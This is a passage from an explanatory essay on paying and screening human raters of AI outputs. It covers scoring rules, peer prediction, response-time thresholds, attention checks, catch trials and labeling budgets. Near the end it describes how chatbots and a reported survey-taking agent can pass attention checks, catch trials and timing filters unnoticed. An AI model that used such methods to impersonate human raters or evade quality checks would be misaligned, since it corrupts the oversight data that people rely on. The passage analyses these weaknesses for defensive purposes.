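| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The simpler rule looks fair but rewards exaggeration.

The payments in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues rewarded raters for overstating their confidence. Raters who said they were 100% confident earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. Those who said 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who said 50% earned $2 either way. Even a rater who has no idea earns $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting to 50%. The researchers say they didn't use a proper scoring rule because they wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn against reading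 the stated confidence as a probability. Raters accepted wrong outputs more confidently after the system was trained. The payments can't explain that change, since they were the same for both versions of the system, but the confidence levels are probably too high.

Proper scoring rules can reward honesty with small payments, but rewarding effort with them is expensive. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who always states 50% earns 0.75 points without reading anything, while a rater who is right 80% of the time and says so earns an average of 0.84. If reading carefully takes effort worth $0.50, the employer must pay $5.56 per point to cover it, which gives the lazy rater $4.17 per item. Subtracting $4.17 from every payment would leave the lazy rater with nothing, but a careful rater who states 80% and is wrong would owe the employer $2.17. Platforms such as Mechanical Turk let employers pay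 bonuses but not impose fines.

### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a scheme that never pays less than zero and pays very little to people who guess. Raters can answer or skip each question, and a few questions in the batch have gold labels. In their example, three questions have gold labels and the reward starts at 10 cents. On these questions, each correct answer doubles the reward, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero, so a rater can earn at most 80 cents.

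Answering a question with a probability $p$ of being right multiplies the expected reward by $2p$, while skipping it leaves the reward unchanged. Raters therefore earn the most on average by answering only when they are more than 50% sure. Comparisons of two answers need a higher threshold, because guessing already gives a 50% chance of being right. To set a higher threshold $T$, the employer multiplies the reward by $1/T$ for each correct answer instead of doubling it. With a threshold of 75% and the same maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 33.75 cents and rises to 45, 60 and 80 cents after one, two and three correct answers.

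Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only scheme that gives raters a reason to skip and answer honestly and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold questions are all wrong. They call the second condition "no free lunch". Together, the two conditions mean that the employer must pay the minimum after even one wrong answer. They also prove that no scheme can withhold all payment from people who skip everything and still reward honest skipping.

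The table compares their rule with one that pays an equal share of 80 cents for each gold question answered correctly. It assumes that each question has two options and that raters never skip.

| Scheme | Average pay for guessing | Average pay at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per correct answer | 40 cents | 64 cents |
| Double or nothing, 3 gold questions | 10 cents | 41 cents |
| Double or nothing, 10 gold questions | 0.08 cents | 8.6 cents |

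Adding gold questions separates careful raters from guessers more sharply but makes the scheme harsher. With ten gold questions, a rater with 80% accuracy earns nothing in 89% of batches. Shah and Zhou argue that such luck evens out because people on these platforms do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, but this argument is weaker if each batch takes an hour.

They tested the scheme on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labeling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 people worked under the usual arrangement, which paid a fixed amount per correct answer and didn't let them skip questions. Another 35 worked under double or nothing, and 35 more under a version with several confidence levels. People made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted under both new schemes, at a similar or lower total cost. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they also took majority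 votes among 3 to 11 people. In most cases the votes under double or nothing contained fewer errors, often half as many or fewer, even though people had skipped some questions.

The experiment changed the form and the payment together, so the option to skip may account for much of the improvement. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, partly because people who see a payment rule only once, for a small sum, are unlikely to work out the best response to it. But in Parrish and colleagues' second debate experiment, where raters could also abstain, a higher confidence threshold did lead to more abstentions.

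### Scoring raters against each other

Many comparisons of AI answers have no gold label. Peer prediction can still pay raters, based on how their reports relate to other raters' reports. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two raters when their verdicts match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that this can penalize honest reporting.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. People have a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. Someone who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next person still has a 54% chance of a good one. If pay depends on matching the next report, the best choice is to claim a good experience. Likewise, a rater who spots a subtle fault that most others miss would do better not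 to report it.

Miller and colleagues pay raters for what their reports predict:

1. Each rater reports a good or bad experience without seeing the other reports.
2. The organizer calculates what the report implies about another person, the reference rater. After a good report, the reference rater has a 71% chance of also reporting a good experience. After a bad report, the chance is 54%.
3. The organizer scores that probability against the reference rater's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

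With the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the reference rater's report. A rater who had a bad experience has an expected score of −0.69 if they say so (0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46) and −0.75 if they claim a good one (0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29). Honest reporting therefore has the higher expected payment, as long as the reference rater is honest too. Raters don't do this arithmetic themselves, and the organizer can add a constant to make every payment positive.

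The organizer scales up the scores to reward effort as well as honesty. In the example, people who try the product and report honestly average −0.632, and people who report a good experience without trying it average −0.656. If raters value the effort of trying it at $0.50, each point must be worth about $21 to justify that effort. A rater's payment for one item can then vary by up to about $19, depending largely on someone else's report.

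The method has two further weaknesses. The organizer must know all the probabilities beforehand. And if everyone reports a good experience without trying the product, each person scores −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 they would average by being honest.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Their scheme applies to items with two possible labels and uses the fact that raters judge many items. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

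1. Choose an item that two raters have both judged. Add 1 if their verdicts match.
2. Choose one other item from each rater's work, making sure that they are different items. Subtract 1 if the verdicts on these two items match.

The second step measures how often the two raters would match by chance. Suppose both raters are 80% accurate and half the items deserve each label. On a shared item, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different items they agree half the time, so the average reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

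If two raters give every item the same label, their labels always match, on the shared item and on the different items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who label by coin toss earn 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 on average. If one rater is careful and the other gives constant or random answers, both earn 0 on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that when everyone works carefully and reports honestly, no rater gains by changing strategy alone, and no other stable arrangement pays raters more.

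For raters with equal accuracy $p$ and a share $h$ of items with one of the labels, the average reward is

$$2(2p-1)^2\,h(1-h)$$

The paper's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, but the full expression at the start of its derivation gives 0.18 for the example. The reward shrinks when one label is much more common. If an AI system gets 95% of its answers right, raters who are 80% accurate at checking them earn only 0.034 points. To cover $0.50 of effort, the employer must then pay $14.62 per point instead of $2.78. The scheme therefore motivates checking least when the system is usually right, which is when raters are most tempted to approve everything. Individual rewards can also be negative. Adding 1 to each reward prevents this but also pays lazy raters.

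Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the idea to more than two labels with a scheme called correlated agreement. It counts two reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would produce. Suppose raters grade answers as poor, good or excellent, and two raters who judge the same answer give these combinations of grades:

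| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 28% | 7% | 5% |
| **Good** | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| **Excellent** | 5% | 11% | 14% |

Each rater gives the grade "good" 30% of the time and "excellent" 30% of the time, so by chance the first would say "good" and the second "excellent" 9% of the time. They do so 11% of the time, which is more than chance, so the scheme counts that pair as agreement. By this definition, honest raters agree on 76% of shared items and 52% of different ones, so their reward is 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24.

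According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the organizer needs to know only which pairs of reports occur more often than chance, not the exact percentages. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates this from the reports themselves. They prove that no other strategy pays raters more than honesty and that reporting without looking at the answers always pays less. But some dishonest strategies can pay the same as honesty. In the example, "good" and "excellent" count as agreeing with the same grades, so a rater who calls every excellent answer "good" is paid no less.

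### Bayesian truth serum

Raters may honestly disagree about the better of two poems, and a rater with a minority opinion shouldn't lose money for reporting it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes a scheme that gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predict. Each respondent chooses an option and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Someone who chooses option $k$ scores

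$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of respondents who choose option $j$, $y_j$ is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for option $k$. The first term rewards choosing a surprisingly common option. The sum, which is never above zero, rewards accurate predictions, and a larger $\alpha > 0$ gives it more weight.

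For example, suppose 40% of raters prefer poem B and 60% prefer poem A, but raters predicted 25% and 75% on average. A rater who chose B scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and one who chose A scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. With $\alpha = 1$, a rater who predicted the shares exactly loses nothing, while one who predicted 25% and 75% loses 0.05.

| Rater's choice | Predicted share for B | Score |
|---|---|---|
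| B | 40% | 0.47 |
| B | 25% | 0.42 |
| A | 40% | −0.22 |
| A | 25% | −0.28 |

Raters don't know in advance which option will be surprisingly common. But people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. A rater who prefers B therefore expects others to underestimate B's support, so B is the better choice even if that rater believes most people prefer A.

The Bayesian Truth Serum suits surveys better than most rating work. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee holds only as the number of respondents per question grows without limit. Many comparison datasets have one rater per pair. Raters must also predict other people's answers, which takes extra time. A later variant works with small groups, but raters can earn the highest possible reward by all giving the same answer without looking at the item. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists applications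 to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

### Agreement on a superficial cue

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters who make no effort can only give constant or random answers. Raters who compare AI answers can also choose the longer one without reading either. If the longer answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, two raters who do this always agree on a shared item and agree half the time on different items. Each earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 on average, almost three times the 0.18 that careful raters earn. The table shows one rater's average reward if length is unrelated to quality.

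| | The other rater works carefully | The other rater picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Work carefully** | 0.18 | 0 |
| **Pick the longer answer** | 0 | 0.50 |

Raters have no reason to depart from what the others are doing, whether that is reading carefully or judging by length. They can all settle on length without conspiring, because length is an obvious cue and many people already favor longer answers. If the longer answer is better 60% of the time, a rater who judges by length while the others read carefully earns 0.06 points with no effort. To keep careful work attractive, the employer must then pay $4.17 per point instead of $2.78.

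Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every peer-prediction scheme that doesn't rely on advance knowledge of how raters' impressions are distributed. Their running example is students who grade each other's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. The argument has three steps:

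1. The scheme sees only the reports, so it pays the same for a given pattern of reports whether the students are reporting quality or length.
2. Among all the patterns that the scheme can elicit, some pay at least as well as others. In some situations the better-paying pattern will come from the superficial cue.
3. Judging quality takes effort and judging length takes none. Even if both patterns pay the same, every student is better off when they all use length.

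This failure would do particular damage in AI training because reward models learn the habits that raters share, and an employer who used peer prediction could end up paying raters to share them. Pairing answers of equal length removes one cue that raters could agree on, but leaves others, such as headings or a confident tone.

### Occasional checks against truth

Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judge a random sample of the items. Raters earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted verdict on those items and a fixed amount on the rest. Their pay doesn't depend on what other raters report, so they have no reason to coordinate. This is the same as the gold-item bonus, so the earlier formula applies. With a tenth of the items checked, a gain in accuracy of 0.3 and an effort cost of $0.50, the bonus is $16.67.

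Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the schemes they consider and under fairly general conditions, using peer prediction on the unchecked items requires at least as many checks as a fixed payment does. Suppose the unchecked items pay $16.67 per point under the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme. Careful raters average $5.00 on a checked item (0.3 × $16.67) and $3.00 on an unchecked one, less $0.50 for effort on each. Raters who all choose the longer answer average nothing on checked items but $8.33 on unchecked ones. Careful work pays the group better only if the employer checks more than 56% of the items, compared with 10% under the fixed payment.

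Dasgupta and Ghosh had taken a different view of random checks, calling them very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. They also showed that in their model, where raters have no superficial cue to agree on, even a small chance of being compared with a trusted rater on each item makes careful work essentially the only stable outcome. Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks and assume that rewards cost the organizer nothing, as with grades or points. An employer who pays money also has to consider how large and uneven the bonuses become.

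Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Staff check the top layer's work, and peer prediction motivates the layers below it. Honest work is the only stable outcome if the top layer has strong enough incentives, but every student must know which layer they are in.

### Tests with people and uses in AI research

Experiments on peer prediction have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies, from 2011, 2012 and 2014, in which participants reported truthfully, and another from 2014 in which participants coordinated on uninformative reports. A peer-grading system based on checks against trusted evaluators worked well over three years of a large course.

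People also need practice to respond to a payment rule as the theory predicts. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which participants learned, with training and feedback, that honesty paid best under a proper scoring rule. Under peer prediction, raters can learn whether their reports paid well, but not whether they were right. Rewards that don't use a scoring formula can also encourage careless rating. Staff at the news site Slashdot, where users earned points for rating comments, noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

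More recent theory considers raters who care about more than their average pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for schemes in which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, so it remains the best choice for a rater who dislikes risk or wants a bonus reserved for top scorers. In machine learning, *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies correlated agreement to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

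The experiments by Parrish and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues paid people for accurate judgments of arguments and AI outputs, and both used gold labels for every item. Researchers can arrange this by choosing tasks with known answers. To check a tenth of a million comparisons of open-ended answers, a company would need 100,000 trusted verdicts. At half an hour each, these would take 50,000 hours, while judging all million comparisons at two minutes each would take about 33,000. Giving the same gold items to many raters reduces that time, as long as the raters don't share the answers.

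## Detecting low-effort ratings

An employer who can't afford many trusted verdicts can instead look for raters who aren't trying and drop their work. Employers usually check how long raters take, whether they read the instructions, how they do on very easy items, how often they agree with others, and what they do on the screen. None of this measures effort directly, so every method misses some careless raters and wrongly flags some careful ones.

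### Minimum response times

Researchers on educational testing have used response times as a sign of effort for more than twenty years. Computer-based tests record how long a student spends on each question, and a student who answers before anyone could have read the question is probably guessing. Wise and Kong (2005) gave each response a 1 if it took longer than a threshold and a 0 if it didn't, then used the average over the whole test to measure the student's effort. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, treats very short times as a sign of disengagement whether or not the test matters to the student.

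The simplest way to set the threshold is to use the same few seconds for every question, or to allow more time for longer ones. A mixture model treats the recorded times as two overlapping groups, guesses and real attempts, and estimates where to divide them. The cumulative proportion method sets the threshold at the time below which answers are right no more often than chance. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues compared five methods on simulated data in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026) and recommend combining the mixture model with the cumulative proportion method.

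Chance accuracy is hard to define because people who guess quickly favor some options over others. In one study of four-option questions that Holopainen and colleagues cite, rapid guessers were right 33% of the time when the answer was B and 14% when it was D.

No time threshold perfectly separates real attempts from rapid guesses. In one of the harder simulated cases, the median time was 1.8 seconds for real attempts and 0.67 seconds for rapid guesses, but guess times varied much more. The table gives the errors these two distributions produce.

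| Threshold | Real attempts wrongly flagged | Rapid guesses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5% | 58% |
| 0.67 seconds | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 second | 12% | 39% |

In an earlier experiment with two-option questions, Holopainen and colleagues used each person's reaction time to decide which responses were guesses. The threshold methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of responses.

For AI outputs, an employer could base the threshold on length. At 400 words a minute, faster than almost anyone reads, the 850-word comparison from the earlier example takes 2.1 minutes. A rater who submits after 30 seconds hasn't read it all, but may not need to if one answer is plainly about the wrong subject. Other raters read one answer properly and skim the second, which takes long enough to look like real work. Wise has also described students who glance at a question, see that they can't answer it, and guess,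 which may be as much effort as was useful.

Recorded times are often wrong as well. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur compared the times Mechanical Turk reported with their own record of when people were working on the page. The two differed by 21 to 37 seconds on average, on tasks that took between one and six minutes. Workers often accept several tasks at once and leave some open while they finish others, so a careless rater with a long queue can appear slow and thoughtful.

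### Attention checks

An attention check tests whether people read the text they are shown. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, disguised one as an ordinary survey question about sports. People who read the accompanying text learned that they should ignore the options and click on the title of the page instead.

In the first experiment, 46% of 213 participants failed the check. They spent an average of 153 seconds on the survey, compared with 191 seconds for those who passed. Participants also said how much they would pay for a soda from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store, and the two versions of the question differed by only a few words. Those who passed offered $3.04 for the resort soda and $2.05 for the grocery store soda, while those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05. The answers of those who failed varied so much that the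 effect disappeared from the combined results.

People who fail the check might think differently about prices. To test this, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave the check to 144 new participants at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. After passing, they offered $3.23 and $2.13 for the soda, much like everyone else. The researchers therefore recommend putting a check early and using it to make people read, so that nobody has to be dropped. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues also describe such checks as increasing attention and systematic reasoning in later tasks (*Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*).

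An instruction check assumes that a rater who skips its instruction also skips the others, which is less likely if the check looks different from the rest of the task. It also doesn't test judgment well, since a rater can read every instruction and still pick the longer answer each time. A single failure is weak evidence of low effort, because in one study 14% of the students supervised in person still failed.

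### Catch trials

A catch trial is an item with an easy, known answer, mixed in with the others to test whether raters are trying. Gold-item bonuses, by contrast, reward raters for judging well. Parrish and colleagues used catch trials for about 10% of the tasks in their 90-second debate experiment. When raters had quotations or arguments, the researchers attached material from a different question to the wrong option, so anyone who looked could see it didn't fit. When raters had only the story, they could find the answer with a quick keyword search.

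The researchers stopped giving work to any rater who had done at least five catch trials in one condition and got fewer than 60% of them right. They removed 6.2% of raters under this rule. Among raters with at least five catch trials, median accuracy was 88.9%.

On items with two options, a rater who guesses at random has a 50% chance of scoring at least 60% on five catch trials, 38% on ten and 25% on twenty. However, Parrish and colleagues monitored accuracy continuously, so a guesser had to stay at or above 60% the whole time. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that they checked accuracy after every catch trial from the fifth onward.

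| Catch trials | Coin-tosser passes a single check | Coin-tosser survives every check so far | Rater with 88.9% accuracy survives every check so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 38% | 19% | 96% |
| 20 | 25% | 8% | 96% |

Repeated checking catches far more guessers, but it also removes about one careful rater in 27, nearly always because of bad luck in the first few trials. It is also slow, because if a tenth of tasks are catch trials, a rater reaches the fifth after about 50 tasks and the twentieth after about 200. Parrish and colleagues accept that a careless rater can do a lot of work before there is enough evidence to identify them, but argue that combining several raters' answers limits the damage.

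Detecting random guessing takes fewer trials when items have more options. Pang and colleagues used four-option catch questions in the timed part of QuALITY and removed anyone who scored below 50% in a round. Someone guessing at random on five such questions would have only a 10% chance of reaching 50%. Accuracy on the catch questions averaged 83.8%, and the researchers removed no one for failing the timed task alone.

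Catch trials are much worse at finding raters who are careless only some of the time. A rater who guesses on three items in ten and otherwise matches the median rater averages 77% on two-option catch trials and passes a single check after five trials 92% of the time. Skimming is even harder to detect, because catch trials that are obvious to an attentive rater are usually obvious to someone who skims.

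### When careless raters are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly careful raters if few raters are careless. Suppose each rater does ten catch trials, and the 60% rule is checked after every trial from the fifth onward. If careless raters answer by coin toss and careful raters are 88.9% accurate, the rule removes 81% of the careless raters and 3.6% of the careful ones.

| Careless raters out of 1,000 | Careless raters removed | Careful raters removed | Careful share of those removed |
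|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 35 | 68% |
| 50 | 41 | 34 | 45% |
| 100 | 81 | 32 | 28% |
| 200 | 163 | 29 | 15% |

The third row uses the average share of rapid guesses in low-stakes tests, which Holopainen and colleagues put at about 10%, although this is a share of responses, not of people.

In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, the rule removed twelve of the 194 raters (6.2%). If all 194 had been careful and had done ten catch trials each, it would still have removed about seven. This is only a rough guide, because many raters probably did fewer than ten and some careful raters would have scored below the median. Even so, an employer can't take the removal rate as an estimate of how many raters were careless.

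Removing only raters who fail two different checks would reduce the number of careful raters removed by mistake. If 50 raters are careless and the second check has the same error rates as the first, with independent errors, the employer would remove 33 careless raters and one careful one, leaving 17 careless raters. In practice the errors are related, because a careful rater who reads English slowly may fail both a timed catch trial and an attention check with a long instruction.

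### Agreement with other raters

An employer who doesn't know the correct answers can have several people rate the same items and look for raters who often disagree with the rest. Pang and colleagues did something similar for the untimed part of QuALITY. They removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round, measured against an answer key that came mostly from the raters' majority vote.

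This worked because the questions had clear answers. The raters' median chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. When the same people judged how much of the text a question required and which wrong option was the most tempting, their median agreement was 0.12 and 0.21, respectively. An employer who removed raters for disagreeing on judgments like these would mostly be removing people at random or minority opinions. The students who compared AI answers for Dsouza and Kovatchev were in between, at 0.43.

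Measuring agreement reliably also takes many shared items. Two raters who are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of two-option items, while a rater who guesses at random agrees with either of them on 50%. After 30 shared items, a rater's agreement rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is half the gap between those two rates.

Rzeszotarski and Kittur add that raters can game agreement measures, and that when the majority is wrong, these measures can make a correct rater look careless.

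### Interaction logs

Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed recording how people work. Their software logged every click, keypress, scroll and mouse movement on the page, along with pauses and switches to other windows. They then trained statistical models on work they had already graded to find which patterns went with bad work. They tried the method on three Mechanical Turk tasks.

| Task | Submissions with logs | What the model predicted | Result | Result of assuming that all work was good |
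|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the nouns in a list of words | 185 | Whether at least 80% of the words were right | 83.2% correct | 63% correct |
| Write keywords for images | 114 | Whether the person had clearly cheated | 93.0% correct | 85% correct |
| Answer questions about a passage | 63 | Number of right answers | Correlation of 0.26 | – |

The logs were useful when good work required a lot of clicking or typing. For instance, people who cheated on the keywords used fewer different characters and took less time. But the model explained only about 7% of the variation in scores for reading, which is closer to what raters of AI outputs do. A rater may study an answer that fits on one screen for three minutes without touching the mouse, and the logs would show the same inactivity if the rater had left the room.

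In the noun task, predictions from the logs alone had a correlation of 0.33 with people's scores. Adding each worker's identity raised the correlation to 0.89. Only 21 people had produced the 185 submissions, so the model could learn who did good work. A rater's past record may therefore predict the quality of their work much better than a log of their latest item. Logs also raise privacy concerns, and 15 of the 200 submissions in the noun task came from browsers that didn't send any.

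In the keyword task, Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked half of the participants to pretend to be clever cheats, doing as little as they could without an inattentive employer noticing. Many still produced acceptable keywords. One explanation the researchers offer is that cheating well was harder than doing the work.

### The costs of filtering

Minimum rating times most disadvantage experts who judge quickly because they know the subject, while maximum times most disadvantage slow readers. Slower raters were no more accurate in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, so dropping the fastest ones might not have improved the data.

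An employer also has to distinguish low effort from low skill, because warnings or better pay may help with the first but not the second. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling combined completion time, the share of useful labels and the accuracy of those labels to sort people who judged the relevance of book pages into spammers and sloppy, incompetent, competent and diligent workers. A slow, inaccurate rater probably needs training or a different topic.

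A wrongly flagged rater can lose future work as well as a payment, because rejections lower their approval rating on Mechanical Turk. Parrish and colleagues accepted only workers with a rating of at least 98% and at least 5,000 completed tasks. A worker with 5,000 tasks and a rating of 98.5% would fall below 98% after 26 more rejections, fewer than the 30 items in the agreement example. Refusing to give a rater further work, as Parrish and colleagues did, harms the rater less than rejecting completed work.

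Raters also adapt. As described earlier, many Mechanical Turk workers do other things until a minimum time has passed. Rzeszotarski and Kittur note that cheats can keep high approval ratings by choosing tasks where employers rarely reject work. Checks may offend careful raters or suggest to them that careless work is normal, although Oppenheimer and colleagues saw no sign of this among their participants.

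### Raters who delegate to AI

Most of these methods work only when cheating well takes nearly as much effort as rating. Language models have made cheating well much easier. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study, estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries of medical abstracts they submitted. The estimate was based on records of the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine-written text.

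*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, first to measure AI use in 168 summaries and then to test ways of preventing it with 720 people. Its two most reliable signs of AI use were impossibly fast work and leftover formatting from ChatGPT's web page, both of which a careful user can avoid. By 2025, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), participants reported routinely using such tools for study tasks.

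AI systems can now also answer surveys without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human participants.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. The journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply in May 2026. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also with authors from Prolific, that found no such infiltration yet. An outside researcher called the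 study rigorous. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots are people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money, and that people buy and sell Mechanical Turk accounts.

These studies cover surveys and writing tasks, so they don't show how many raters of AI outputs delegate their judgments to chatbots. But rating is easy to delegate, because the rater only has to paste the prompt and two answers into a chatbot, ask which answer is better and click. Raters paid per item earn far more per hour this way than by reading the answers.

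A rater who has a chatbot do the judging would probably pass every check described above. A chatbot can follow a hidden instruction and will usually get a catch trial right. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will agree with each other more often than careful people do, so an employer who filters by agreement may remove the people who judged for themselves. The rater can also wait three minutes before submitting, so a normal response time no longer shows that a person did the judging.

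Interaction logs offer some evidence of low effort, since they can record copied text and time spent in other windows. But they don't show when a rater photographs the screen with a phone, and an AI agent that controls the browser can scroll and click as a human would. Supervising raters in person would be more reliable, but the employer would also have to pay for the supervisor's time.

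## Dividing a labeling budget among items, raters and minutes

An employer who has decided how to pay raters and check their effort still has to divide a fixed number of hours. Nine hours is enough to rate 540 items once for one minute each, 60 items nine times for one minute each time, or 60 items once for nine minutes each.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes how the organizers of a track at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, divided their labeling budget. AI systems answered questions and could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and a judge had to decide whether a passage supported the sentence. Passages typically had 500 to 1,000 characters, so reading all 20 would take roughly 7 to 14 minutes per sentence. The organizers had judges check only each sentence's first citation, which let them cover more topics but left the other citations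 unchecked.

### More raters or more minutes

The fixed-deadline formula given earlier, $\Phi(0.5\sqrt{t})$, allows a comparison of raters with minutes. If $2N+1$ raters each have accuracy $p$ and make their mistakes independently, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the accuracy of their majority vote as

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

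where $i$ counts the wrong votes. The table divides nine minutes of judging in three ways. Its last column adds two minutes for each rater to read the item before judging.

| Raters and minutes | Accuracy on honest items | Accuracy on misleading items | Total minutes with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater, 9 minutes | 93% | 7% | 11 |
| 3 raters, 3 minutes each | 90% | 10% | 15 |
| 9 raters, 1 minute each | 89% | 11% | 27 |

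On honest items, the single slow rater does best. In the model, nine separate minutes produce as much evidence as nine consecutive minutes, but a vote counts a rater who is barely leaning one way as much as one who is nearly sure. The nine raters would also reach 93% accuracy if they reported how strongly the evidence leaned and the employer added up their reports. With plain votes, it takes 15 one-minute raters to beat the slow one. Reading time widens the gap because each rater has to read the item. In the 27 minutes that the nine raters need, one person could read for two minutes, judge for 25 and be right 99% of the time.

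The ranking reverses when more time stops improving a rater's accuracy. The rater used earlier to illustrate Wickelgren's curve never gets above 84%, however long the time limit. If 15 minutes are available for an item, one such rater scores 84%, while three working five minutes each score 81% individually. Their majority vote scores 90% if their mistakes are independent, for example because each is ignorant of something different.

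### Mistakes that raters share

Neither extra raters nor extra minutes help when an item misleads everyone. On the misleading items in the table, nine raters are wrong 89% of the time and the slow rater 93%. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe an extreme case in which every rater gets the same items right and the same items wrong, so a vote of any size is only as accurate as one rater.

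Real raters fall somewhere in between. In the abstract-labeling experiment described earlier, He and colleagues collected 20 labels per piece of text from each interface. The best method of combining these labels was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4 alone was 83.6% accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to those from one interface raised accuracy to 87.5% with the best method. The crowd was better at recognizing findings and GPT-4 was better at every other category, so each corrected some of the other's mistakes. One more similar rater would probably have improved accuracy much less than GPT-4 did.

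Majority voting also loses its advantage when raters differ a lot in skill. Under Sheng and colleagues' formula, a majority vote of three raters who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater alone. An employer who can identify the best rater should then give that person the time budgeted for all three ratings.

### More items or more minutes

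Training a reward model does not require every verdict to be right, so the employer can also trade accuracy for more items. Suppose careful raters would prefer answers with a worked example in 55% of pairs, and a developer wants the reward model to learn this preference. If raters are right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are random, the recorded share is $50\% + (2p-1)\times 5\%$. That is 51.9% with one-minute ratings and 54.3% with nine-minute ratings.

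The number of ratings needed to detect a gap from 50% grows with the inverse square of the gap. Near an even choice, a rating of accuracy $p$ is therefore worth about $(2p-1)^2$ error-free ratings. The table gives this value per rating and per unit of time spent.

| Minutes of judging | Accuracy | Value of one rating | Value per minute | Value per minute with 2 minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
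| 1 | 69% | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.466 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| 9 | 93% | 0.751 | 0.083 | 0.068 |

If reading took no time, the shortest ratings would be the most efficient. With two minutes of reading, the most efficient judging time is a little over four minutes. Eleven hours of rater time would then cover 220 ratings with one minute of judging each (equivalent to 32 error-free ratings), 110 with four minutes (equivalent to 51), or 60 with nine minutes (equivalent to 45). Any judging time between three and six minutes comes within about 4% of the maximum efficiency. The 850-word comparison used earlier takes 3.6 minutes to read, which raises the most efficient judging time to between five and six minutes.

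These figures apply only to random mistakes, not to habits that raters share.

### Labeling the same item more than once

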